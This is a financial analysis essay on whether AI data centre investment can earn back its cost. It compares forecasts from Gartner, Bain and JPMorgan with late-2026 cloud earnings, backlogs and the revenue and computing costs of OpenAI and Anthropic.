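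These revisions are not necessarily all bad news. Baron Fung of Dell'Oro attributed the change to bigger budgets announced by cloud companies, greater availability of power, and higher commodity costs. Higher commodity costs make the revenue problem worse, because owners must earn back more money from the same amount of computing. But cloud companies may be raising their budgets because customers want more computing than the companies can supply, in which case revenue forecasts should rise too. A shortfall calculated from new spending figures and old revenue figures will look worse than it is.

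### A warning about debt from Basel

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, also worries about the AI buildout, but for a different reason. Its annual economic report came out on 28 June, and Shaping Tomorrow's *AI’s Reported Profits Rest on an Accounting Guess* summarises the opening chapter, which discusses the risk that the buildout ends as the dot-com boom did. AI spending now outpaces the cash that hyperscalers earn, pushing them towards debt and opaque circular financing.

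Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI developer, the developer uses the money to rent computing from a cloud company, and the cloud company uses the rent to buy more chips. Every company involved can report growing sales although no new customer has paid for anything. Circular financing affects some shortfall estimates more than others. Gartner counts what businesses and consumers pay for AI, so its $3.6 trillion should mostly exclude money that only circulates among these companies. Anyone who measures demand by the sales of chipmakers and cloud companies would have to subtract that money.

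The BIS is less reassuring than Gartner about the hyperscalers. Gartner thinks their varied income could sustain AI investment for years, but if their spending already exceeds their cash flow, they can sustain it only as long as lenders and shareholders are willing to cover the difference. According to Shaping Tomorrow, the International Monetary Fund warned in April that borrowing to buy equipment that quickly becomes outdated makes future earnings and share valuations more uncertain. Both institutions published months before Gartner, so neither was responding to its forecast. They are concerned about what poor returns would do to the financial system, so their warnings don't belong in a comparison of revenue targets.

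### Why the totals can't be ranked

The other estimates look comparable, since each sets a revenue target that the industry seems likely to miss. They measure quite different things:

| Estimate | Revenue needed | Period | Required return | Whose revenue counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequoia, 2024 | $600 billion | To pay for one year's chip purchases | No rate of return; a 50% gross margin for companies using the chips | Companies that sell AI products |
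| JPMorgan, 2025 | About $650 billion | Every year, indefinitely | 10% | The AI industry as a whole |
| Bain, 2025 | $2 trillion | Yearly, by 2030 | No rate of return; a ratio of revenue to capital spending | The AI industry as a whole |
| Bain, 2026 | More than $6 trillion | Yearly, by 2031 | Hart reports none | The whole market for AI services |
| Gartner, 2026 | $8.5 trillion | Cumulative, through 2030 | 12% | Owners of AI data centres |

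Gartner's total is the largest in the table, but spread over the five years from 2026, its $8.5 trillion comes to $1.7 trillion a year, less than a third of the yearly revenue Bain says is needed. Bain counts everything that customers pay for AI services, while Gartner counts only what reaches the data centre owners, which it expects to be at most 30% of what customers spend. At that share, customers would have to spend about $5.7 trillion a year for the owners to collect $1.7 trillion, which is close to Bain's figure. Some of that agreement is luck, since Gartner's figure is an average up to 2030 and Bain's is for 2031.

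Bain's $4.2 trillion gap is for one year and Gartner's $4.9 trillion gap is for five, so the similar totals don't mean the two forecasts agree.

The two firms disagree about how much customers will spend. On the likeliest reading of its figures, Gartner expects AI software, services and consumer products to bring in $4.4 trillion in 2030. Bain expects existing services to bring in $1.8 trillion in 2031. Consulting and similar work accounts for some of the difference, but without the $1.2 trillion Gartner expects from AI services, its total would still be $3.2 trillion. Bain predicts a shortfall because it expects today's products to sell too little, while Gartner predicts one because it expects most of the money to go to companies that own few data centres. Each firm's forecast weakens the other's reasoning. If customers spent the $4.4 trillion Gartner expects, Bain's gap would shrink from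 $4.2 trillion to about $1.6 trillion.

JPMorgan's estimate is the one that is hard to reconcile with Gartner's forecast. Gartner's ceiling of $3.6 trillion for the data centre owners averages $720 billion a year, which is already above JPMorgan's target of $650 billion. For 2030, 30% of $4.4 trillion is $1.3 trillion, twice the target. Spending plans have grown since November 2025, so JPMorgan's target would be higher today, but even if it had doubled, the industry would meet it in 2030 on Gartner's revenue forecast.

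The words "in perpetuity" probably explain much of this. If an asset lasted forever and cost nothing to run, a $100 billion investment would need to yield only $10 billion a year to give a 10% return. Equipment that is worthless after six years must yield about $23 billion a year for the same return. A perpetual revenue target is reasonable for land or a power connection, but for chips it is reasonable only if it includes enough money to replace them every few years. How much JPMorgan allowed for replacement matters far more than the difference between its 10% and Gartner's 12%.

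Even the spending that these revenue targets are meant to pay for is uncertain. For 2030 alone, IDC forecasts $1.21 trillion of spending on AI infrastructure, Gartner $2.16 trillion on data centre systems, and Dell'Oro more than $3 trillion on data centres of every kind. The firms are counting different things, and a revenue target based on Dell'Oro's figure would be about two and a half times as high as one based on IDC's, even with the same assumptions about returns, chip lifetimes and customers.

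## The case for continuing to build

Two weeks after Gartner's announcement, Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet reported their results for July to September 2026, and their executives told investors why they intend to keep building. They argue that customers want more computing than the companies can supply, that this shortage will last for years, and that the opportunity is too big to approach slowly. They rely much more on what customers are buying now and have signed up to buy than on forecasts of the AI market.

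### Cloud sales

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Azure and Google Cloud, the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, are all growing faster than they were a year ago. The 2026 figures below come from Amazon (2026), Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026) and Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). The 2025 growth rates come from the analyst firm Constellation Research.

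| Cloud business | Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | Increase on a year earlier | Growth rate | Growth rate in the same quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | $46.0 billion | $13.0 billion | 39% | 20% |
| Azure | $33.2 billion | $10.8 billion | 48% | 40% |
| Google Cloud | $30.7 billion | $15.5 billion | 103% | 34% |

Together they took in about $110 billion, $39 billion more than a year earlier. Google Cloud, the smallest of them, added the most revenue. It had already grown by 82% in the second quarter, according to Alphabet's chief executive, Pichai (2026), in the *Q2 2026 earnings call*.

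Operating profit also rose, from $11.4 billion to $17.8 billion at AWS and from $3.6 billion to $11.1 billion at Google Cloud, whose profit margin rose from about 24% to 36%. Companies that have built too much usually cut prices to fill their machines, and there is no sign of that in these margins so far.

Cloud revenue includes more than AI, though. Gartner expects customers to spend only $42 billion on AI-optimised IaaS in 2026, while the extra revenue of these three businesses is about $157 billion a year. Most of the growth must therefore come from outside Gartner's category: ordinary computing and storage, and AI services that customers pay for by use.

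Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said on the company's October earnings call that he sees "a strong linkage between AI spend and growth in our revenue for core services" (quoted in Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). Customers want to run AI close to their data, so they move the data to AWS, where the AI also uses ordinary processors and storage. If that's right, Gartner's attributable revenue understates what AI is worth to a hyperscaler. A neocloud that only rents out AI chips gets much less of this benefit.

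It is hard to tell how much of the ordinary growth would have happened anyway. Jassy also said that about 85% of the world's IT spending still goes on computers at customers' own sites, and that this will shift towards the cloud over the next 10 to 20 years (鲍, 2026, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, which includes a Chinese translation of the call). That shift could produce a lot of growth without AI.

### Customers waiting for capacity

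Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told analysts, "We still have demand that exceeds supply" (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Microsoft spent less in the quarter than analysts had predicted, partly because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, Hood said.

Amazon makes the same claim over a longer period. In July, Jassy said that Amazon wouldn't have enough capacity for all its customers in 2026, and probably not in 2027, and called the demand it already had for 2028 "striking" (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q2 Earnings*). In October, according to 鲍, he said that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, which is more than two million a year, and that customers were taking the capacity almost as soon as it was ready.

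These executives need shareholders to tolerate heavy spending, and a shortage is the best reason they could give. The shortage is probably real, since sales could hardly grow this fast if many machines were idle. But it exists at today's prices, and it doesn't show how much customers would buy at prices high enough to give the owners a 12% return. Customers who fear a shortage may also reserve more computing than they need, and those reservations would shrink once supply caught up.

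Higher spending also doesn't always mean more capacity. Amazon raised its planned capital spending for 2026 from $200 billion to $220 billion, and Jassy gave the cost of memory chips as the main reason (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period*).

Nvidia's results are even more impressive than the cloud companies'. In November it reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about twice as much as a year earlier. Although this is strong evidence of demand for chips, it does little to show that building AI infrastructure is profitable. Nvidia's revenue is largely spending by the companies doing the building, so it counts as a cost in Gartner's calculation.

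Nvidia's revenue was slightly higher than the combined revenue of AWS, Azure and Google Cloud in roughly the same three months. That isn't alarming in itself, because Nvidia has many other customers and a chip can generate revenue for several years. But it means cloud revenue has to keep growing quickly for these purchases to pay off.

### Signed orders

A company's backlog is the value of signed contracts it has yet to fulfil. AWS's backlog grew from $200 billion (Constellation Research, *AWS Q3 revenue growth accelerates to 20%, best growth since 2022*) to $578 billion (鲍) in the year to the end of September. Microsoft's rose by 73% to $677 billion, though this covers all its commercial contracts, including those for office software. Google Cloud's was already $155 billion in September 2025, before its growth accelerated (Constellation Research, *Google Cloud Q3 revenue surges 34% as backlog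 hits $155 billion*).

AWS's backlog is worth about three years of sales at the current rate. Earlier in 2026, Jassy wrote on Amazon's website that the company wasn't investing approximately $200 billion "on a hunch" and that customers had already committed to a substantial part of the AWS capacity it was paying for. These commitments are a better answer to Gartner than the growth rates, since a customer who has signed a contract has to pay even if its plans change.

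However, much of the backlog depends on a few AI developers. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion on AWS between May 2026 and April 2036, whether or not it uses the computing, according to *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit* (Herrera, 2026). Jassy put OpenAI's commitment at over $100 billion. If most of that money has yet to be spent, the two companies account for more than a third of AWS's backlog. Microsoft said in January that OpenAI alone accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion backlog.

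Jassy describes the AWS backlog as diversified, and it does include many customers besides Anthropic. But the backlog's value depends on whether customers can pay, and Anthropic has promised its computing suppliers at least $389.9 billion in total. If Anthropic couldn't keep those promises, Amazon would lose both contracted revenue and some of the value of its investment in Anthropic, into which it has put about $18 billion.

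Anthropic's $110 billion is also spread over ten years, an average of only $11 billion a year, and Amazon will have replaced most of the chips it is installing now long before 2036. Amazon will therefore have to spend some of the revenue from its backlog on equipment it hasn't bought yet, so not all of that revenue is a return on today's spending.

### Jassy's trillion dollars

Jassy expects AWS's revenue to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, and believes it can reach $1 trillion a year within five to ten years, which is more than all of Amazon takes in today. Jassy argues that if this forecast is right, it makes sense to spend a great deal in a short time. Spreading the spending over 25 years might be more convenient, Jassy told analysts, but "that's not the world that we live in" (quoted in Fitzgerald).

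The potential profits might justify the spending. A business that kept its present 39% profit margin at $1 trillion of revenue would make about $390 billion of operating profit a year, or $310 billion after tax at 20%. That would be a 12% return on $2.6 trillion of capital, which is nearly 12 years of spending at Amazon's 2026 rate.

However, it matters a great deal whether AWS takes five years or ten to reach $1 trillion in annual revenue. Its revenue is running at $184 billion a year, and two years of 40% growth would bring it to about $360 billion. Reaching $1 trillion in five years would then take three more years of about 40% growth, while reaching it in ten would take less than 14% a year after 2028. An investor who wants a return of 12% a year should value $100 of profit at $57 if it arrives in five years and $32 if it arrives in ten.

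The profit margin is uncertain too. According to 鲍, Jassy said that margins on AI were improving quickly, and faster than those of AWS's older services did at the same stage. That suggests AI margins are still lower than those of the older services. As AI becomes a larger share of AWS's sales, the average margin could fall even if both parts of the business do well.

Growth at Jassy's rate wouldn't clearly prove Gartner wrong, even if AWS, Azure and Google Cloud all sustained it until 2030, two years longer than he forecasts. Growing by 40% a year from combined revenue of about $440 billion in 2026, they would collect about $4.8 trillion over five years. Their parent companies account for up to 60% of this year's AI infrastructure spending, and 60% of Gartner's $8.5 trillion target is $5.1 trillion. They would come close to that amount, but only if every dollar that customers pay for ordinary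 computing and storage counted towards the target. The $4.8 trillion leaves out what the companies earn from using the data centres for their own products, such as Google's search engine.

### Too little or too much

Executives can justify building without being sure of forecasts like this one. Alphabet's Sundar Pichai argued on an earnings call in July 2024 that the risk of investing too little was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much. If Alphabet did overshoot, he said, it could use the infrastructure elsewhere in the company. Jassy made a related argument in October 2026, that Amazon has to invest to stay in the lead.

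The reasoning is easiest to follow with invented numbers. Suppose a company that builds too much loses $30 billion on idle machines, and a company that builds too little loses $90 billion of future profit because its customers go elsewhere and stay there. A 25% chance of losing $90 billion is as bad as a 75% chance of losing $30 billion. The company should therefore build if it thinks the chance of strong demand is above 25%. In general:

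Lowest chance of strong demand that justifies building = cost of building too much ÷ (cost of building too much + cost of building too little)

A company can therefore be right to build even if it thinks demand will probably disappoint, so heavy spending isn't good evidence that executives are confident about demand.

The argument assumes that growth will soon use up any surplus. If a company has 30% more capacity than its customers need and demand grows by 40% a year, customers will need all of it within about nine months. If demand grows by only 10% a year, that will take almost three years, about half the life of a six-year server. But a company is most likely to have a surplus when growth has slowed. Pichai's reassurance is therefore strongest if builders have only misjudged the timing by a little, and much weaker if the whole market turns out smaller than they expected.

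The cost of building too little is also hard to estimate. Google Cloud's revenue has risen from 46% of AWS's a year ago to 67% now, so a company can lose ground quickly. But Google's gain also suggests that a company can catch up after falling behind, which makes a permanent loss of the market less likely. Jassy expects six to eight AI models of similar quality to coexist within two or three years, with most companies using several. Moving all of a company's data to another cloud is harder than switching models, so the risk of permanent loss is probably a better argument for building cloud platforms than for building models.

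The argument can also be right for each company but wrong for all of them together, because if demand is weak, they will all have spare machines at once and find it very hard to rent them out. Building too much therefore costs a neocloud with debts to repay far more than the hyperscalers' version of the argument assumes.

### New demand from better AI

The builders also expect AI sales to grow as the technology becomes more capable. A company might pay a small monthly fee for a chatbot, but it could pay much more for an agent that does work it would otherwise pay people to do. An agent that works for hours also uses far more computing power than a chatbot writing a short answer.

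Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said that as agents take on more valuable work, "consumption opens up business-funded demand" (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*). He presumably meant that departments will pay for agents out of the budget for the work itself, which is usually much larger than the software budget. The number of customers paying for Microsoft's Copilot assistant by use grew by more than 75% in the quarter, though that growth could be from a small base.

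New AI abilities can also create work that didn't exist before. AI models now find unknown security flaws in software at an unprecedented rate, so companies have more flaws to fix. Amazon has introduced a service that finds and repairs them automatically, and Jassy said it had attracted more interest than any previous Amazon security service. Someone forecasting AI sales two years ago from the products then available would probably have missed this. Bain's $4.2 trillion gap would look less daunting if AI kept creating markets like this one, but no one can predict their size.

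Revenue doesn't rise in proportion to use. Bedrock, the AWS service that runs models from several developers, handled nearly 17 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) as a year earlier, while Fortune 500 companies' spending on it rose nearly sevenfold. These figures cover different groups of customers, but if spending by all customers rose at the same rate as the Fortune 500's, revenue per token fell by almost 60%.

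Falling prices needn't hurt the owners, because the cost of producing a token is falling too. But falling prices make it harder to predict how many data centres the world will need. According to Fitzgerald, Meta told investors that its AI assistant, Muse, takes a great deal of computing to run, and that the company expects to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. If most of that gain comes from using less computing, people would have to use Muse ten times as much to keep the same number of machines busy. They may well do so, but the builders are assuming that use will grow faster than efficiency for years.

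### Profit so far

Fast sales growth can still produce a poor return if a company has to spend too much to get it. Alphabet's cloud revenue doubled in a quarter when its free cash flow, the cash from operations left after capital spending, was minus $9.1 billion, according to *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026). Chittum reports that Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% the day after the results, partly because investors worried about slower growth in search advertising. Amazon's shares fell about 7% after its results, while Microsoft's rose about 4%.

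Companies pay for equipment up front, so negative cash flow doesn't prove that the return will be poor. Comparing the extra profit with the money invested is more useful. AWS's operating profit was $6.4 billion higher than in the same quarter of 2025, or about $26 billion a year. After tax at 20%, that is a 12% return on an investment of about $170 billion. Amazon as a whole spent about $211 billion on property and equipment in the past twelve months, including robots and satellites. The same calculation for Google Cloud gives a 12% return on about $200 billion, and Alphabet as a whole spent $132 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

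These are the best figures in the builders' favour. Some of the extra profit came from ordinary cloud services and older equipment, but the total is large enough to suggest that AWS and Google Cloud are currently earning roughly the return Gartner asks for.

That could change as depreciation on recent purchases starts to reduce profits. A company starts to charge depreciation only when equipment is ready for use, so the latest and largest purchases have hardly affected profits yet. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion in the third quarter. It says that about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years, and the rest on data centres, which last between seven and 40. If the data centres last 20 years on average, that quarter's purchases will add about $1.6 billion to Alphabet's quarterly costs for the next six years.

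A full year of spending at that rate would add about $6.5 billion a quarter in depreciation, more than half of Google Cloud's current operating profit, although Alphabet's other businesses would bear some of it. Google Cloud could easily afford this if its revenue kept growing at close to today's pace. If growth slowed sharply, Alphabet would still have to record the depreciation for years, even on machines that customers no longer wanted.

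## How much AI revenue reaches data centre owners

Gartner assumes that data centre owners will collect no more than 30% of AI revenue, because asset-light companies will make most of the sales. The claim about sales is plausible, but a company without data centres has to rent computing from data centre owners, so part of its revenue goes to them.

### Where $100 goes

Suppose a law firm pays $100 for an AI tool that reviews contracts. The company that makes the tool pays an AI developer $50 to use its model, and the developer pays a cloud company $30 for computing. The amounts are invented, but Anthropic currently spends nearly 60% of its revenue on computing, about the same share as this developer.

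| Company | Books as revenue | Pays to the next company | Has left for other costs and profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application company | $100 | $50 | $50 |
| AI developer | $50 | $30 | $20 |
| Cloud company | $30 | – | $30 |

The three companies together report $180 of revenue, but the law firm paid only $100. Anyone who adds up the revenue of all AI companies counts some of the money two or three times. Depending on the method, the data centre owner's share of this sale is:

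- nothing, if the whole sale counts as revenue of the application company, which owns no data centres
- 17%, if the owner's $30 is divided by the $180 that all three companies report
- 30%, if it is divided by the $100 that the customer paid

The last method is the right one for judging whether customers are paying enough to support the data centres.

If Google sold the same tool using its own model and machines, it would book the whole $100, so all of the revenue would go to a provider with significant infrastructure. But computing might still account for only $30, with the rest going to programmers, sales staff and profit. The share of revenue that infrastructure owners earn can therefore be higher or lower than the share that pays for infrastructure.

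Gartner doesn't say publicly whether its $3.6 trillion includes the rent that developers pay. It describes the total as revenue that "can be attributed to AI data centers", which suggests that it does. But it explains the low total by pointing to asset-light companies, as if none of their revenue reached the owners. If Gartner did leave out the rent, its total would be much too low. Suppose asset-light companies earn 55% of the about $12.7 trillion that customers spend from 2026 to 2030, and pass 30% of that revenue on to data centre owners. The owners would then collect another $2.1 trillion, for a total of $5.7 trillion, which is still $2.8 trillion short of Gartner's target.

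Gartner forecasts $42 billion of spending on AI-optimised IaaS in 2026. Anthropic's computing will cost about $29 billion this year even if the bill doesn't grow in the fourth quarter, which would leave $13 billion for OpenAI and every other customer. Either Gartner's category leaves out much of what AI developers rent, or the forecast is far too low.

Sales through cloud companies can also be counted twice. When a customer buys access to Anthropic's Claude models through AWS, Azure or Google Cloud, Anthropic books the full price as revenue and treats the cloud company's cut as a cost, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. If the cut is $20 on a $100 sale, adding the two companies' revenue would give $120, which is more than the customer paid. OpenAI counts only its own share of sales through some partners, so it would book $80 on the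 same sale. This difference makes Anthropic look somewhat bigger relative to OpenAI than it is.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn and spend

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two biggest independent AI developers, are growing very quickly. The OpenAI figures below come from 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), which cites Bloomberg and the Wall Street Journal. Most of the Anthropic figures come from Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile that draws on Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing. The figure for Anthropic's annualised revenue comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

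| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10.0 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Increase on the previous quarter | Nearly 50% | 47% |
| Compared with a year earlier | About 2.6 times | About 12 times |
| Computing costs | Part of about $20.9 billion in total costs | $9.9 billion |
| Operating loss | $10.9 billion (adjusted) | $0.6 billion |
| Latest annualised revenue | About $50 billion (September) | About $81 billion (October) |

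OpenAI is a private company, so its computing bill is harder to determine. The upper limit is its total costs of $20.9 billion (revenue plus adjusted loss).

Anthropic spent 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing in the third quarter, almost double the 30% that Gartner assumes for AI revenue as a whole. That was up from about 48% in the second quarter, but far below the first nine months of 2025, when Anthropic spent $1.72 on computing for every dollar of revenue. The third-quarter rise came largely from renting $5.0 billion of computing at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under Anthropic's long-term contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Data centre owners benefit from those high prices for now, but Anthropic plans to replace the short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity.

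The 58% also includes computing for training and research. If Anthropic's revenue grew faster than its research budget, the percentage would fall.

Anthropic's accounts suggest that the 30% share Gartner assumes for data centre owners could be too low for the later years. The share depends on what customers buy. Consulting and other services make up nearly half of this year's AI spending outside infrastructure, according to the November forecast that IT之家 printed, but only a little over a quarter of the $4.4 trillion that Gartner expects in 2030. If data centre owners received 5% of the money spent on services and 40% of the rest, their share would rise from 23% in 2026 to about 30% in 2030, as Gartner assumes. If they received 58% of the rest, the proportion that Anthropic passed on, their share in 2030 would be 44%.

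At 44%, owners would collect about $1.9 trillion in 2030. They would need about $2.4 trillion to be on course for a 12% return, if running costs took 30% of their revenue. A higher share would therefore close much, but not all, of the gap in 2030. An average of 58% is probably too high, because an ordinary software company that adds a few AI features spends much less of its revenue on computing than an AI developer does.

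Gartner may also be underestimating how much customers pay the developers. It forecasts $58 billion of spending in 2026, with $28 billion going to generative AI models and $30 billion to AI agents and assistants. Anthropic and OpenAI will take in at least $77 billion this year, even leaving out OpenAI's first quarter and assuming no growth in the fourth. Gartner may count some of that as AI software, a $458 billion category. If it doesn't, its figures leave out some of the industry's fastest-growing revenue, and the part from which data centre owners receive the most money.

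The cloud companies' results are less helpful because the headline revenue of AWS, Azure and Google Cloud combines AI with ordinary computing and storage. Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, has reported AI separately, and expected its AI revenue to reach $4.4 billion a year by the end of 2026, according to a news item published with The Information's *Anthropic Flexes Pricing Power as Its Customers Willingly Eat the Cost*. That is about a twentieth of Anthropic's annualised revenue.

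The distinction between asset-light companies and infrastructure owners is also starting to become less clear. Anthropic is building up its own dedicated infrastructure, called Anthropic Direct, which accounts for much of its planned spending on computing (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). If Gartner reclassified Anthropic as a provider with significant infrastructure, $81 billion of annualised revenue would move into Gartner's total for infrastructure owners, although customers would be paying no more than before.

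### AI that nobody buys

A count of AI sales leaves out some of the most profitable uses of AI. Google and Meta use AI to choose which advertisements people see, but advertisers pay for the advertisements, not the AI. Google also builds its Gemini models into its search engine and Android phones. If these features keep people using Google, they may be worth a great deal even if they produce no AI sales.

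Gartner's public text refers to "enterprise and consumer AI revenue", which Hong describes as revenue from AI software, services and consumer products. The text doesn't mention advertising, search or companies' use of AI in their own work, and Gartner's spending table has no category for advertising. So the $3.6 trillion probably leaves out the money these uses bring in, while the $7 trillion of spending probably includes the data centres that support them. That would be a serious flaw in the comparison, because it would count the cost of these uses but not the benefit.

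Suppose a company sells $200 billion of advertising a year, and better AI raises that by 5%. If the extra $10 billion a year is left after the costs of running the machines, it is enough to earn 12% a year on about $41 billion of equipment that lasts six years. A few companies with very large advertising businesses could justify a lot of data centres this way.

It is much harder to believe that advertising could close the whole gap. $4.9 trillion over five years is nearly $1 trillion a year. Some of the gains would also come at the expense of other data centre owners, for example if Meta's AI won an advertiser from Google. A search company may have to spend heavily on AI answers just to keep its existing users. That spending could be a sensible way to avoid losses, but it brings in no new revenue to pay for the equipment.

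Companies also use AI to do their own work more cheaply. If Amazon uses $200 million of its own computing to save $1 billion in wages, its profit rises by $800 million without any AI sale. If it had bought the same computing from Microsoft, Microsoft would have booked the $200 million as revenue. The same difference arises in training new models. Google Cloud books revenue when Anthropic rents Google's machines to train a model, but when Google trains Gemini in its own data centres, it books no revenue until customers pay for Gemini.

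Measuring the profit each company earns on its data centres, including savings and extra advertising revenue, would avoid these problems. But an outsider would have to guess how much a company would have earned without AI, and the company itself may not know.

### How fast revenue has to grow

Even the $3.6 trillion that Gartner considers inadequate would require fast growth. If data centre owners earn an amount R from AI in 2026, and this multiplies by x every year, their total for 2026 through 2030 is:

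R × (1 + x + x² + x³ + x⁴)

Gartner hasn't published a figure for R. In November it forecast that customers would spend about $1.18 trillion on AI other than infrastructure in 2026. 30% of that is $355 billion, which is probably too high an estimate of R because services take a large share of today's spending. With the 5% and 40% rates used above, R would be about $270 billion.

A lower figure is possible too. At third-quarter rates, Anthropic's computing and the whole of OpenAI's costs come to about $123 billion a year. That leaves out every other AI company, but it counts all of OpenAI's salaries and marketing as if they were rent. The table shows the yearly growth that three different starting points would require:

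| Attributable revenue in 2026 | Growth needed to reach $3.6 trillion | Growth needed to reach $8.5 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| $125 billion | 95% a year | 154% a year |
| $250 billion | 55% a year | 106% a year |
| $355 billion | 36% a year | 84% a year |

Starting from $355 billion, owners would have to collect $4.1 trillion in 2030 alone to reach the $8.5 trillion target. That is nearly all of the $4.4 trillion that Gartner expects customers to spend on AI that year, including what they pay consultants. So to reach the target this way, owners would need a bigger share of AI spending, and customers would also have to spend much more than Gartner expects.

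OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about five times as much from customers in the third quarter as a year earlier, a much faster increase than any in the table. Cloud revenue at Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet grew by about 56%, and the AI part may well have grown faster.

However, a developer's revenue can grow much faster than the rent it pays. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was 13 times what it had been a year earlier, while its computing costs were 4.3 times as high. This is good for Anthropic, which used to spend far more on computing than it earned, but it means that developers' sales growth overstates how fast data centre owners' revenue is growing.

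Anthropic's growth has already slowed, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Its annualised revenue rose from $65 billion in July to $81 billion at the end of October. At that pace, it would still at least roughly double in a year, but few companies of that size keep doubling for long.

These two companies could change Gartner's total by themselves if their combined revenue kept doubling every year. With that growth, if they took in $80 billion in 2026 and continued to spend 58% of revenue on computing, they would pay about $1.4 trillion for computing through 2030, or 40% of Gartner's ceiling for all AI revenue attributable to data centres. But their combined revenue in 2030 would be $1.3 trillion, more than Gartner expects customers to spend this year on all AI outside infrastructure.

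Anthropic has already promised part of that money. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases now total $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing and related infrastructure. Of that, $451.6 billion is due by the end of 2030, which is an eighth of the $3.6 trillion. The $900.9 billion total is much higher than the $389.9 billion of supplier commitments mentioned earlier, probably because it includes short-term deals and leases that haven't started. Some of the money will go towards chips that Anthropic leases for its own infrastructure, so it isn't all cloud revenue.

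### Falling prices and rising use

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, it cost about 0.04 cents.

If customers only ever bought the abilities that AI has today, prices would fall each year to a thirteenth of the previous year's level, and use would have to grow 13-fold a year just to keep revenue level. For revenue to grow from $355 billion to $3.6 trillion, use would have to grow about 18-fold every year. To reach $8.5 trillion, it would have to grow about 24-fold every year.

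Many customers move to better models as soon as they can. According to Sacra, Anthropic charges $10 per million output tokens for Sonnet 5.5, $20 for Opus 5.5 and $50 for Fable 5.1. A customer who could now do last year's work for almost nothing may spend more on harder work.

Anthropic's accounts show a much smaller effect on actual revenue. Nolan reports that contractual discounts and the price cuts that came with new models reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Its revenue still rose by $5.4 billion. Without the cuts, revenue would have been about 3% higher if customers had used just as much. If Epoch's rate had applied to everything Anthropic sells, its prices would have fallen by almost half in those three months. The $600 million doesn't include what Anthropic loses when customers switch to its cheaper models.

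OpenAI also cut prices aggressively during 2026 and still increased its revenue by nearly 50% in a quarter (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*). New models and a greater focus on agents also contributed to the growth. Some of the new business may have come from Anthropic, whose growth slowed over the same months. A customer who switches between the two developers changes which data centre owner receives the rent, but doesn't necessarily increase the total rent paid.

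The effect of a price cut on data centre owners depends on the reason for it. If a developer accepts a lower profit margin and customers respond by using more AI, the owners benefit by renting out more machines. If the developer instead cuts the price by using less computing, as Meta hopes to do with Muse, the owners could gain or lose. Suppose a task used to require $1 of computing and now requires 10 cents. If customers do eight times as many tasks, the owners' revenue falls by 20%, even though customers get far more out of AI. If customers do 12 times as many, it rises by 20%.

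Fast growth in AI use is compatible with either side's forecast. Falling prices are one of the main reasons use grows, and a small difference in how strongly customers respond to lower prices would add up to trillions of dollars by 2030.

### When suppliers fund their customers

Some of the money that data centre owners collect was originally their own. In April 2026, Amazon committed another $25 billion to Anthropic, $5 billion of it up front, according to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*. Some of that may come back to Amazon through Anthropic's ten-year commitment to AWS.

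A simplified version of the deal shows how the money circulates:

1. Amazon pays $100 for new shares in Anthropic.
2. Anthropic pays the $100 to AWS for computing.
3. AWS books $100 of revenue.

Amazon has its $100 back, less the cost of running the machines, and it also owns the shares. The shares will be valuable if customers later pay Anthropic enough. Otherwise, Amazon will have exchanged computing for shares worth little, and the $100 of revenue will have made demand look stronger than it was.

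Amazon can also report a gain when other investors value Anthropic more highly. It raised the value of its Anthropic shares by about $50.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to the company filing quoted in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. That gain is neither cash nor cloud revenue, so it doesn't narrow Gartner's gap.

As of late 2026, Anthropic is no longer a good example of a company that needs its suppliers' money to rent computing. Its customers have been paying for most of its computing, and its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used in the first nine months of the year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated that it had raised $141 billion from investors and still had $131 billion on hand.

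OpenAI depends much more on investors. Its costs were about twice its revenue in the third quarter, and it was raising more money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, The Straits Times reports. Microsoft, another investor that is also a supplier, has spent more than $100 billion on OpenAI, according to The Information. That includes its $13 billion investment and the cost of building and running data centres for OpenAI.

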